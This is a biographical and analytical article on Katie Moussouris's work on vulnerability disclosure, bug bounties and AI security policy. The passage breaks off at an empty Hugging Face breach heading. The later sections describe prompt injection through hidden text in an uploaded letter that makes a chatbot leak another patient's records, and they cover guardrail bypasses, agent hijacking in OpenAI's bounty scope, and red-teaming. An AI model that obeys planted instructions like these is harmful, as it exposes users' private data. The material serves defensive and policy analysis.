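# Katie Moussouris on vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and AI security policy

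## Her career and the disclosure system she helped to build

Katie Moussouris is an American computer security specialist who has spent most of her career working on what should happen when an outsider finds a security flaw in someone else's software. She started Microsoft's first bug bounty, advised the US Department of Defense in the years before it launched Hack the Pentagon, and co-wrote the two international standards on reporting and fixing software flaws. She now runs a consultancy, Luta Security. In 2026 she turned to artificial intelligence, writing about the flaws that AI tools find in software, an AI agent's break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and US export controls on two Anthropic models. Her arguments about AI use terms and procedures that the security field developed well before AI.

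### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Suppose a small firm sells appointment software to dental clinics, and each clinic runs it on its own server. A patient who is a programmer opens her booking in a browser and notices that the page's address ends in a number. She changes the last digit and sees a stranger's name, phone number and treatment, because the software checks that she has an account but not whether the booking is hers.

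This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something its owner did not intend. ANSI's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2019), the American edition of one of the two standards, bases its formal definition on whether the behaviour violates "an implicit or explicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters here because nobody at the clinic ever wrote down that patients may not read each other's bookings.

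If the patient posts her discovery online, she exposes every clinic that uses the software before a fix exists, but if she keeps quiet, a thief may find the same flaw by changing a digit. The usual solution is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which she reports the flaw privately and publishes only once the firm has had time to act. A firm that has a published channel for reports and a set of rules, but doesn't promise payment, has a vulnerability disclosure program. If it also pays for valid reports, it has a bug bounty.

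Moussouris (2018) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Katie Moussouris* that 94% of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, had no published way to report a security hole in 2015. Someone who found one could also face legal action under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

The dental firm does have an address, and someone there acknowledges the report and gives it a tracking number. (The first edition of ISO's disclosure standard, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2014), recommended a reply within seven calendar days.) The firm then triages its reports, sorting them into valid, duplicate and false, and ranking the valid ones by urgency. An engineer tries the trick on a test server and it works. Nobody has reported it before. Any patient with an account could do it and the records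 are medical, so the firm ranks the report first.

A developer looks for the cause rather than repairing only that page, and finds the same missing check on the invoice page. She adds the check in both places, then tests that a stranger's booking no longer opens and that patients and receptionists can still open the ones they should. The firm ships the update with an advisory, a notice telling clinics which versions have the flaw, how serious it is and what to install. The clinics still have to install the update. Once the fix is out, the patient can publish her own account, and the advisory credits her if she wants. A week later, a clinic discovers that the print function still leaks names, and the firm has to revise both the fix and the notice.

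Disclosure is much harder when the missing check is in a component that a dozen other companies have built into their own products. In this situation, called multiparty disclosure, the companies all need to repair it at about the same time, because the first to publish gives attackers a clue to the flaw in the others' products.

### The two standards

Moussouris co-wrote and co-edited both ISO/IEC 29147, on vulnerability disclosure, and ISO/IEC 30111, on vulnerability handling. ISO and IEC are international bodies that set technical standards. The current editions date from 2018 and 2019. According to ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), 29147 covers the interface between a vendor and the people who find and report flaws, and 30111 covers investigation, triage and repair, whether the report came from outside or from the vendor's own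 staff.

In the dental case, ISO/IEC 29147 covers the contact address, the acknowledgement, the messages to the patient and the published advisory. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the engineer's work to reproduce the flaw, rank it, find its cause, run the two sets of tests and ship the update. The two standards connect when the report comes in and again when information about the fix goes out. Both apply to the leaking print function, 30111 to the new code and 29147 to the corrected notice.

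Much of 30111 concerns management. A vendor must have an internal policy, which should set out who is responsible at each stage, how to stop details leaking before a fix exists, and a target schedule for repairs. Top management should make sure the resources are available.

On the public side, 29147 requires a vendor's disclosure policy to contain only a preferred way to make contact. A disclosure timeline and a statement on legal matters are optional. One reason for this flexibility, given in the introduction to the ANSI edition, is that reports are too numerous, and too often incomplete or inaccurate, for one fixed process to suit every case.

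Vendors are free to ignore both documents. ISO confirmed the disclosure standard, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), in 2024 but now lists it for revision. ISO's draft of the new edition, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes* (2025), extends the scope from vendors to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure". A companion document, BSI's *Cybersecurity. Multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling*, applies the same stages, from preparation to post-release, to groups of vendors that share a flaw.

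Moussouris has also reported a flaw herself, and the process was messier than in the dental example. In a podcast interview, Wittes, Moussouris and Patja's *Katie Moussouris on Bug Bounties* (2024), she described accidentally discovering that she could stay in a room on the audio app Clubhouse after appearing to leave it. She could still listen and speak, and moderators could not remove her. It took her a couple of weeks to find a security contact. She first got an automatic reply, and then a person told her to register with a bug bounty platform. She refused because such platforms typically bind finders to silence until the company fixes the flaw, and she wanted to be free to warn users if it never did. Clubhouse eventually released a patch, and she published her findings. Other people then told her they had reported the same flaw, some close to a year earlier, and that Clubhouse had ignored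 them. She thinks it answered her because she had said she would go public.

### Microsoft, 2007 to 2014

Her first notable security job was as a penetration tester at @stake, a company that grew out of the hacker group L0pht. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and list the weak points. She then founded a vulnerability research program at Symantec and joined Microsoft in April 2007, according to Microsoft's slides for the 2008 Black Hat security conference.

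A year into the job, she publicly pledged that Microsoft would not sue or press charges against people who responsibly reported flaws in its online services (Naraine, 2008, *Microsoft Picks New Song for Hacker Slow Dance*). Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* credits her with persuading the company to take that position.

In 2007 she also persuaded Microsoft to agree to Microsoft Vulnerability Research, a program that looks for flaws in other companies' software that Windows customers commonly use and reports them privately. She told Wittes and colleagues she had argued that harm to the wider Windows software ecosystem harms the internet as a whole. When Microsoft announced the program in August 2008, Moussouris (2008) illustrated the need for it in *Threats in a Blender, and Other Raisons d'être* with two flaws that researchers had reported separately,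 one to Microsoft and one to another company. Each company had rated its own flaw as fairly minor. One of the researchers then saw that an attacker who combined the two could remotely run programs on a victim's computer. The program helped the two companies coordinate their response, and handling cases involving more than one company became part of the program's work.

Microsoft became a finder as well as a vendor when it searched other companies' software for vulnerabilities, but it had no rules for that role. In the same interview, Moussouris said she ended up writing the company's first formal disclosure policy, which covered its roles as a finder of vulnerabilities and as a receiver and coordinator of reports. Microsoft still runs the program.

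Getting Microsoft to pay for flaws took longer. By her account it was already receiving between 250,000 and 300,000 emails a year about potential problems, not counting spam, and all of them were free. Nobody there was eager to add a cash reward. But Google had begun paying in 2010, and its browser was taking users from Microsoft's. She moved in steps, first winning agreement to pay for defensive ideas. Then in June 2013 Microsoft's *Heart of Blue Gold* (2013), a post under her name, announced three programs:

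- up to $100,000 for a new technique for getting past the protections built into Windows 8.1
- up to $50,000 more for an idea for defending against such a technique
- up to $11,000 for a critical flaw in the preview version of Internet Explorer 11, during its first 30 days only

The large sums went to techniques because an attacker can use one technique to exploit many flaws. Blocking a technique stops a whole class of attacks, while ordinary bounties remove flaws one at a time.

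The 30-day window reflects her main argument for paying, which was about timing. Researchers were finding flaws in preview versions and holding them back until the finished product shipped, when millions of people already had it. Her explanation for the delay has shifted slightly. In another of her Microsoft posts, *Filling A Gap In the Vulnerability Market* (2013), she wrote that brokers who bought flaws for defensive use typically paid only after release. In the 2024 interview, she said researchers were waiting for credit, because Microsoft thanked finders in its security bulletins and issued none for flaws that affected only a preview. Both could be true, and a reward at the start of the preview addresses either. Under either explanation, Microsoft did not have to outbid the governments and criminals who buy flaws to use them, and she said plainly that it was not trying to.

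The early results supported her position. Two weeks in, she reported that Microsoft had received more submissions than in an average month, some of them from people who had rarely or never dealt with the company directly. These were Microsoft's own figures from a launch period, and the total was "over a dozen", so her monthly average must have covered far fewer reports than Microsoft received overall. By October Microsoft had paid $28,000 to six people for Internet Explorer flaws and the full $100,000 to one researcher, James Forshaw, for a new attack technique, according to The Next Web's *On Patch Tuesday's 10th birthday, Microsoft awards first $100,000 bounty* (2013).

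### HackerOne and Hack the Pentagon

Moussouris left Microsoft in 2014 for HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Such a platform is essentially a ticketing system that takes in reports, does the first round of triage and handles payment. SecurityWeek's *HackerOne Secures $9 Million, Appoints Katie Moussouris Chief Policy Officer* described her job as promoting and legitimising security research among companies and lawmakers. In Threatpost's *HackerOne Bug Bounty Platform Lands Top Microsoft Security Expert*, she similarly spoke of "making room for research that's helpful and not harmful".

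The Pentagon was the biggest organization she persuaded to try a bug bounty. Hack the Pentagon, the first bug bounty in the history of the US federal government, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016. It covered five public websites, including defense.gov, and excluded critical networks. More than 1,400 people registered, and over 250 of them sent in at least one report. The department judged 138 reports to be valid and unique, and fixed all the vulnerabilities they described. The pilot cost $150,000. About half of that went to the finders, an average of a little over $500 per valid report. These figures come from DoD News' *Defense Secretary Ash Carter Releases Hack the Pentagon Results* (2016) and the US Digital Service's report *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*.

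The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. No firm did that audit, so the saving is a guess. The fact that earlier penetration tests had missed these flaws is better evidence for the method. According to a separate Department of Defense document, the first report arrived 13 minutes after the start, and 1,189 came in overall. Only about one in nine was therefore both valid and new. HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, sorted the reports, and the department had a team ready to fix the flaws as the reports came through.

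Accounts differ on how much of this was her doing. Moussouris says that Michael Sulmeyer, then at the Pentagon, heard her lecture on the economics of Microsoft's bounties and asked her to brief the department, which began a conversation that lasted several years. Her current biography, LABScon's *Katie Moussouris* (2026), says she led the launch. DoD News credits the idea to the Defense Digital Service, the department's in-house technology team, and neither official account mentions her. Her own statement to the Senate, that she advised the department for years and that the program resulted, is narrower and broadly consistent with the official accounts.

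The 25-day pilot contest also led the department to begin writing a standing disclosure policy, so that anyone could report a flaw in its systems without fear of prosecution.

### Luta Security and government work

Moussouris went on to found Luta Security, and the British government was an early partner. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced a pilot for receiving vulnerability reports in March 2017, according to SecurityWeek's *UK's NCSC Adopts HackerOne for Vulnerability Coordination Disclosure*. AusCERT's *Katie Moussouris* (2018), a conference biography, names Luta as the centre's partner in its first disclosure pilots. According to Tech Monitor, Luta's role was to check that the centre followed good practice, while HackerOne supplied the platform and the security firm NCC Group assessed the reports.

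The work continued after the pilot. By April 2024, the Cabinet Office was taking over the reporting service as a permanent operation and hiring a contractor to triage the hundreds of flaws that researchers find on government websites each year, according to Trendall (2024), in *Cabinet Office signs up cyber security firm to assess vulnerabilities*.

She has served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US federal panel that investigated major security incidents, and on an information security and privacy board at the standards agency NIST. She was also a technical adviser to the US delegation in talks on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, and she still serves on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee.

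Luta sets up and manages disclosure programs and bug bounties, so it earns money from the subject on which Moussouris gives her opinions. In *Katie Moussouris*, a page on the company's website, she invites organisations that want to build or improve one to get in touch. NetCaucus' *Katie Moussouris* presents Luta as the first and only firm to offer consulting based on the two ISO standards and on her own "maturity model", which grades how well an organisation copes with reports. Moussouris therefore sells help in following standards she helped to write. Her criticism of bounties could also bring Luta business, since a company that decides its internal repair work is the weak point is a likely customer. But she held this view before Luta existed. In July 2013, she wrote "You can't pen-test or bounty your way to security" in a post promoting Microsoft's new bounties.

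## Her case that fixing, not finding, is the bottleneck

By 2018 General Motors, United Airlines and Starbucks were all inviting outsiders to report flaws. In Senate testimony that February, Moussouris urged more caution, saying that bounties were producing more bug hunters but not necessarily more people to fix what they found. In many countries the average bounty hunter could earn more than a software developer, which draws people away from development work that is already short-staffed. She wanted fewer "Hack the x" bills modeled on Hack the Pentagon unless someone had first assessed whether each agency could sustain the defensive work.

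The hearing followed a breach at Uber. The company had paid $100,000 to hackers who took its customers' data, and it had passed the payment off as a bug bounty. Moussouris contrasted that with the $10,000 an honest finder might get for reporting a bug. She argued that if companies pay far more for stolen data than for bug reports, more data will be stolen.

### Bounties without repairs

Moussouris calls a program that improves only appearances "bug bounty Botox". She has used the phrase since at least 2019, though its meaning has shifted slightly. At the Black Hat conference in 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounty Botox*, she applied it to organisations that pay for flaws, keep the reports secret under non-disclosure terms and never fix them. Two years later, talking to Wittes and colleagues, she applied it to companies that fix each bug but never ask why their developers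 keep making the same mistake. In the dental example, such a company would fix the booking page and leave the invoice page vulnerable.

Moussouris told Computer Weekly that the secrecy terms can also defeat their own purpose, because only the first finder gets paid. A second person who finds the same flaw gets no money, has no contract and has every reason to publish. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) made a related point in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, arguing that private reporting is a good idea only as long as the finder can still threaten to publish. Moussouris added that she often sees "a big pile of unfixed bugs" at well-funded public companies. Her experience with Clubhouse was similar, as the company had 10 million users, $100 million from investors and a bounty, but only five employees and no security team.

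Zoom was much larger and had the same problem. Before the pandemic, it was using both major bounty platforms and couldn't keep up with the valid reports. Then the volume rose sharply. Moussouris says Luta cut the backlog by about 40% in ten weeks.

The platforms see their job differently. In US Senate testimony printed in *Senate Hearing 115-656*, HackerOne's chief executive, Marten Mickos, argued that outside hackers find flaws more cheaply than employees or consultants do, and catch ones that scanners and permanent testing teams miss. He said customers had found and fixed over 63,000 vulnerabilities through HackerOne, and that fixing them was up to the customer. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice has defended the secrecy of private bounties by citing customers' legal, regulatory and risk-management concerns, according to G5 Cybersecurity's *Bug bounty platforms buy researcher silence, violate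 labor laws, critics say*.

HackerOne also had a good answer to her 2022 charge, in TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*, that its 20% commission on each bounty was a "perverse incentive" to push prices up. The company said it had retired that model six years earlier and that only a very small, shrinking fraction of customers still paid the fee.

Neither side has good numbers on the main question. Moussouris draws largely on organisations that called Luta because their programs were in trouble, so her cases can't show how common the trouble is. Mickos's total counts repaired flaws but not valid reports that are still open. The two do agree on who has to make the repairs. Hack the Pentagon went well partly because the department had a team waiting to make them. Supporters of starting with a bounty say it cheaply shows a company where to begin. Moussouris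 accepts that it finds the obvious flaws, but says the company typically doesn't build anything further.

### AI-written reports and minor bugs

AI has made this imbalance much worse for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and whose maintainers are often volunteers. In January 2026 curl, a free data-transfer tool built into a huge range of products, dropped its bounty because of a flood of reports, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pays for flaws found in popular open-source projects, stopped taking submissions in March. It later cut its rewards by up to 75%, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*.

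The early problem was false reports. In July 2026 Moussouris told TechFinitive, in *Don't panic, says Katie Moussouris*, that "AI slop and hallucinations" had led curl to close its bounty, but that more of the reports were now real, though not very important to the project. Real reports take more work than false ones. A maintainer can close a false report after showing it is wrong, but must decide whether a minor bug is worth fixing and, if so, write and test the fix.

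She also warns against discarding minor bugs, because attackers can chain several of them into something serious. The two minor flaws she wrote about in 2008 are an example. In an earlier interview, The Record's *The nature of bug bounty programs is changing*, she said attackers exploit lower-severity bugs far more often than critical ones, though she gave no figures.

This warning is right, but it makes the queue harder to manage. Using severity scores is the quickest way to cut a list of a thousand reports, and she is saying it isn't safe. Someone who knows the product then has to work out which minor bugs could combine, and the projects lack such people. Finders could share the burden by sending a fix with the report. When the volunteers behind the video software ffmpeg asked Google to do this in November 2025, Moussouris (2025) hoped Google would use its AI repair tool, CodeMender.

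### The Project Glasswing figures

The best numbers on the gap between finding and fixing come from Anthropic. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partners used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. It published the first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and has since kept a public dashboard, last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

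| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May figures for review and confirmation come only from the 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical, while the November figures include candidates of every severity.

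Moussouris told TechFinitive that the 23,000 candidates had "distilled down to maybe 1,500 valid positive issues", but that misreads the figures. People had checked 1,752 candidates and confirmed 1,587 of them, or 90.6%, as real flaws. Over 20,000 were still waiting to be checked, including 4,450 that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic projected that all 6,202 candidates with those ratings would eventually yield nearly 3,900 flaws that really were high or critical.

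Her argument about what "valid" means is stronger. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if someone has already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the code. The number of flaws worth a maintainer's time is therefore lower than the number confirmed.

In Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026), Moussouris calculated that maintainers had patched only 6% of the reported bugs (97 of 1,596). In a later post she called those 1,596 "valid reported bugs", but 1,129 of them had been reported without any outside check. The numbers of reported and confirmed bugs were almost equal in May, but this was a coincidence, and the two sets were largely different. Among the reported bugs rated high or critical, maintainers had patched 75 of 530, or 14%.

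Anthropic gave three reasons for the low totals. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it weird that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it wouldn't release in detail.

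By November maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, double the share in May. Over the same months the number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The comparison is rough because some of those reports were only days old and Anthropic has removed duplicates from its totals. But these factors are unlikely to account for a tripling, so the increase supports her case. However, the biggest backlog comes before flaws are reported. For about 28,000 candidates, no outside firm had finished a review and no maintainer had received a report. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noticed the same backlog five months into the project, when only 9.8% of findings had reached a maintainer.

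Some organisations patch quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says the work went faster largely because the code was their own. An organisation with staff and control of its software can evidently keep up much better than a volunteer who gets a stranger's report.

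Moussouris also argues that writing a patch is only half of the job, because users then have to install it. Her May post cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of cases, more often than by any other route. She says the overwhelming majority of these flaws already had a patch. She doubts that organisations can simply patch faster when the queue is ten times longer, and recommends exposing fewer systems to attack and getting better at detecting intruders.

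### Gold Eagle

The US government responded to the flood of reports with Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse set up under an executive order of 2 June 2026. It is meant to check findings, decide which repairs come first and keep participants from scanning the same software twice. Moussouris responded in July in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*. She accepted that a clearinghouse could help a great deal if it removed false and duplicate reports before maintainers saw them, but she doubted whether this one could do so.

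Gold Eagle can coordinate only its own members, and everyone else will keep scanning and reporting as they like. The Linux Foundation, the software company Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had all started overlapping efforts in the previous month. A central body also cannot rank repairs correctly for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency at once. Moussouris pointed out that the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, ranks updates by four criteria, at least two of which depend on the organisation. She also questioned whether the government had the basics in place, since keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts had sat in a public code repository for six months.

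She made four recommendations, for private organisations as well as the government:

1. Start with the process for handling known bugs, and find its gaps before inviting reports of new ones.
2. Measure repair rates, time to patch and how often bugs recur, both before and after the program starts.
3. Plan for a break-in, because a central store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target.
4. Change the incentives, through liability laws for commercial software vendors, public money for open-source maintainers, and a required share of closed-source profits for the open-source code those products use.

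The third recommendation matches her objection to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which makes companies tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In both cases, more people learn of a flaw before a fix exists. Gold Eagle can reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because it has to collect the reports to identify duplicates.

Liability is the most far-reaching of her proposals, and her account of it has varied. She told Computer Weekly that software makers should answer for errors much as carmakers answer for safety defects. In 2024, however, she told Wittes and colleagues that blanket liability wasn't feasible, partly because it could stifle innovation and favour established firms. She preferred liability for negligence, and wanted it to extend to investors who push a start-up to win users before it hires a security team. The narrower version is easier to defend.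 A court would need to tell negligence from bad luck, and the repair records in her second recommendation would be useful evidence.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by perhaps 70% of websites, tested the disclosure system on a very large scale. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Most of the dates below come from *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026).

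- **11 August:** Calif, a security firm working in an OpenAI program called Patch the Planet, reported the first flaw to PHP. The security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August.
- **18 September:** OpenAI, which had independently found the same underlying cause, sent PHP further ways of attacking it.
- **17 October:** Security companies saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.
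- **20 October:** The flaws' official identifiers leaked. PHP announced that a fix was coming and moved the release up by a day, while distributors were still preparing their versions. Half an hour later Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake.
- **21 October:** Chainguard, which had received the patch in confidence, shipped it more than six hours before the agreed time. PHP then released the fix to everyone, and a wave of attack activity began shortly afterwards.

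A week later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by saying that attacks had already begun. The PHP Foundation called it a unilateral break of the embargo and said its team had found no working public exploit. Both statements can be true, because attackers can use an unpublished exploit. The first attempts came three days before the identifiers leaked, so that leak can't have caused them. Either information about the flaws got out earlier or someone else found the flaws.

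Moussouris compared the episode with 2008, when she helped the researcher Dan Kaminsky bring companies together to fix a flaw in the internet's address system. Kaminsky could ask a small community not to speculate, but the details still leaked 13 days after the patches. Her first lesson from PHP2Shell is that each additional finder is another party who could leak the secret. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, guidance from a long-established coordination centre, gives the same warning and adds that longer embargoes are more likely to leak.

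Lorenc said that after a researcher mentioned a coming PHP bug, his team used a leading AI model to find the same flaws that night. Moussouris's other lesson is that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." She expects many more such cases as people use AI to examine the same widely shared code.

PHP2Shell complicates the contrast between finding and fixing. PHP's volunteers and staff had a patch ready 71 days after the first report, within the usual 90, and the difficulty was releasing it to everyone at once. But if a hint and one night are enough to rediscover a flaw, 71 days is a long time to keep it secret. Faster finding makes slow repair more dangerous, which supports her position better than the size of the backlog does.

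### People and AI in security work

In her Gold Eagle post, Moussouris wrote that "validation and fixing are still largely human work". Anthropic agreed about validation in its November update, calling human review "the rate limiting step". Six outside firms reproduce and assess its findings. Yet Anthropic now sends most of its reports without that review, in some cases because maintainers asked for the raw findings. AI already does a good deal of the fixing, as the 2,100 patches from business customers show. Moussouris allows for AI-written patches, but says people still have to check that they don't break anything.

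She also told TechFinitive that companies want to hire people back because "they are cheaper and more accurate". Her claim about accuracy looks wrong for the newest models, at least on whether a bug is real. By November the outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, and Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, judged that the model's false alarm rate was better than human testers'. AI is worse at judging how serious a bug is. In the May sample, 493 of the 1,587 real flaws, almost a third, were less serious than the model had rated them, which supports her complaint that AI tends to overstate its findings.

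She gave no cost figures, and said in the same interview that nobody would know the right mix of people and AI until AI prices settled. She thinks results depend more on the "harness", the instructions and checks an expert builds around the model, than on the model itself. Lorenc's team is a fair example, since skilled people told the model where to look.

She told Computer Weekly that AI agents would eventually replace human bug hunters, and that so many jobs would disappear across the economy that governments should tax AI companies to fund a universal basic income. An AI testing system, XBow, had already topped a bounty leaderboard by working systematically through flaws that are relatively easy to find. People who might have learned the trade on those flaws now have to compete with it, and she asked where "the next bug bounty expert" would come from.

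## Reporting, testing and investigating failures of AI systems

AI systems have flaws, and the disclosure procedures that Moussouris helped to write suit some of these much better than others. She has written less about flaws in AI systems than about the bugs AI finds in ordinary software. Her post on the Hugging Face breach, Luta Security's *OpenFace*, ends with an offer to update companies' "vulnerability management and insider threat processes for the AI era", so she evidently expects that existing processes can be adapted to AI agents. The post doesn't discuss what a vendor should do when someone reports that its chatbot gave a harmful answer.

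### A leaked booking and a bad answer

Suppose the dental software firm adds a chatbot that runs on a large AI company's model. A patient uploads a referral letter containing an instruction in hidden text, and the chatbot follows it and prints another patient's appointments. This is prompt injection, an attack in which instructions planted in a document or web page take over an AI system. It resembles the original booking flaw. The patient can report it, an engineer can reproduce it, and the firm can stop the chatbot from opening any record except the user's own.

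Suppose the chatbot tells someone with toothache to take a dangerous dose of painkillers. The AI company trained the model, the dental firm wrote the chatbot's instructions, and the clinic may have added its own advice, so it isn't obvious who should receive the report. There is also no faulty line of code to repair. An engineer who asks the same question may get a safe answer nine times out of ten. More training or a filter can make the bad answer rarer, but a differently worded question may bring it back.

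Ranking the severity of bad medical advice from an AI system is just as awkward. Security teams usually rank a flaw by what an attacker could do with it, but here there is no attacker, and the harm depends on who asked and whether they believed the answer. Bad medical advice arguably doesn't even meet the disclosure standard's definition of a vulnerability, since it violates no security policy.

### What AI vendors accept

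The rules that AI vendors publish differ in roughly the same way. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Piao, Li and Woods studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They chose the companies from the market analyst Gartner's product lists because many firms advertise AI but use very little of it. They then searched bounty platforms and company websites for policies, and compared these with 320 real incidents and 260 academic articles.

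Of the vendors studied, 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that about 40% of the vendors ran a bounty, 16% ran a disclosure program without payment, and 8% offered only an email address or similar channel. These results are much better than those of the world's largest companies in 2015, according to the figure Moussouris gave the Senate.

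The earlier version also gives the share of policies that accept each type of AI flaw:

| Type of flaw | What it means | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Copying a model by studying its answers | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | Subtly altered inputs that a model misreads | 80% |
| Prompt injection | Planted instructions that take over a system | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe output | Dangerous or abusive answers | 45% |
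| Guardrail bypass | Getting a model to do what its guardrails should stop | 27% |
| Hallucination | False statements that a model presents as fact | 17% |

Only 48 vendors mentioned AI, so each percentage is based on a few dozen policies at most. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is still too wide to be due to sampling chance. Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble theft or intrusion, but mostly reject complaints about what a model wrote.

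But most of the incidents in the study involved harmful content. Piao and colleagues conclude that vendors and academic researchers concentrate on technical flaws, while people more often report harmful content. This comparison probably overstates the mismatch, because the incidents come from a public database with contributions from journalists, users and researchers. An offensive chatbot reply is much more likely to appear there than a flaw that a company quietly fixed.

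Vendors also have a practical reason to exclude guardrail bypasses. If a company paid for every successful one, it could end up paying for many rewordings of the same trick. Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2013 and offered its largest rewards for techniques that worked across many flaws. An AI vendor could likewise pay for new methods that defeat its guardrails across many subjects, but not for individual examples.

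Companies that build models do better than the rest. Nearly half mention AI flaws in their policies, and only 8% have no reporting channel, compared with 68% of the firms that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Companies whose policies mention AI are also much more likely to promise legal protection to people who find flaws (67% against 18%), the kind of promise Moussouris won from Microsoft in 2008.

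### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty, alongside its existing one for security flaws, for problems that "pose meaningful abuse and safety risks" without counting as vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of:

- planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time
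- an OpenAI agent taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or doing something else that could plausibly cause material harm
- model outputs that reveal proprietary information about its reasoning, and other leaks of company secrets
- ways to evade suspensions, bans and controls against automated use

Guardrail bypasses are out of scope. OpenAI handles some of them in private campaigns, such as one on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

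As that last condition shows, OpenAI has made AI flaws fit the bounty system by favouring those that most resemble software bugs. The finder has to show an effect in an OpenAI product that the company can reproduce. OpenAI must also be able to describe the harm and, preferably, fix the flaw. The hidden text in the referral letter would meet most of these tests if the chatbot were OpenAI's own. The painkiller advice might not, because nobody can say exactly what to change.

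The 50% threshold makes triage easier but leaves out some serious attacks. A planted instruction that works only one time in ten would still hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 read it. A low success rate matters less in a bounty for ordinary software, where an engineer who can trigger a flaw at all can usually trace it.

### Red-teaming

Vendors use AI red-teaming to look for many of the failures that their bounties exclude. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully or insecurely. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), it has quickly become the main approach to testing AI models, and governments have written it into policy.

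People use the term "red-teaming" for very different activities. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, members of the public took turns trying to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. A small team of biologists might spend weeks checking whether one model could help someone make a weapon, and a company might have one model attack another overnight. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed such exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found that they differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results. They argue that red-teaming is useful, but that treating it as an answer to every AI risk comes close to "security theater". Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a model unless the company also explains who tried what, for how long and what it changed afterwards.

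Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 products at Microsoft. Their paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking. Benchmarking gives every model the same questions and compares the scores, so it can show whether a new version gives bad medical advice more often than the old one. A red team can discover a kind of bad advice that nobody thought to include in the benchmark, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in normal use. A vendor needs both methods, and a way for outsiders to report problems that both miss.

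There is little record of Moussouris's own views on AI red-teaming. Her main posts on AI in 2026 are about software flaws, the Hugging Face breach and US policy, and don't assess red-teaming as a method. The security conference LABScon (2026) scheduled her keynote for 17 September but didn't list its subject. In 2013 she wrote that nobody can "pen-test or bounty" their way to security, which would apply easily to AI, but she was writing about software. The criticisms above are other people's. She does have a clear position on the danger that a test itself can create.

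### The Hugging Face breach

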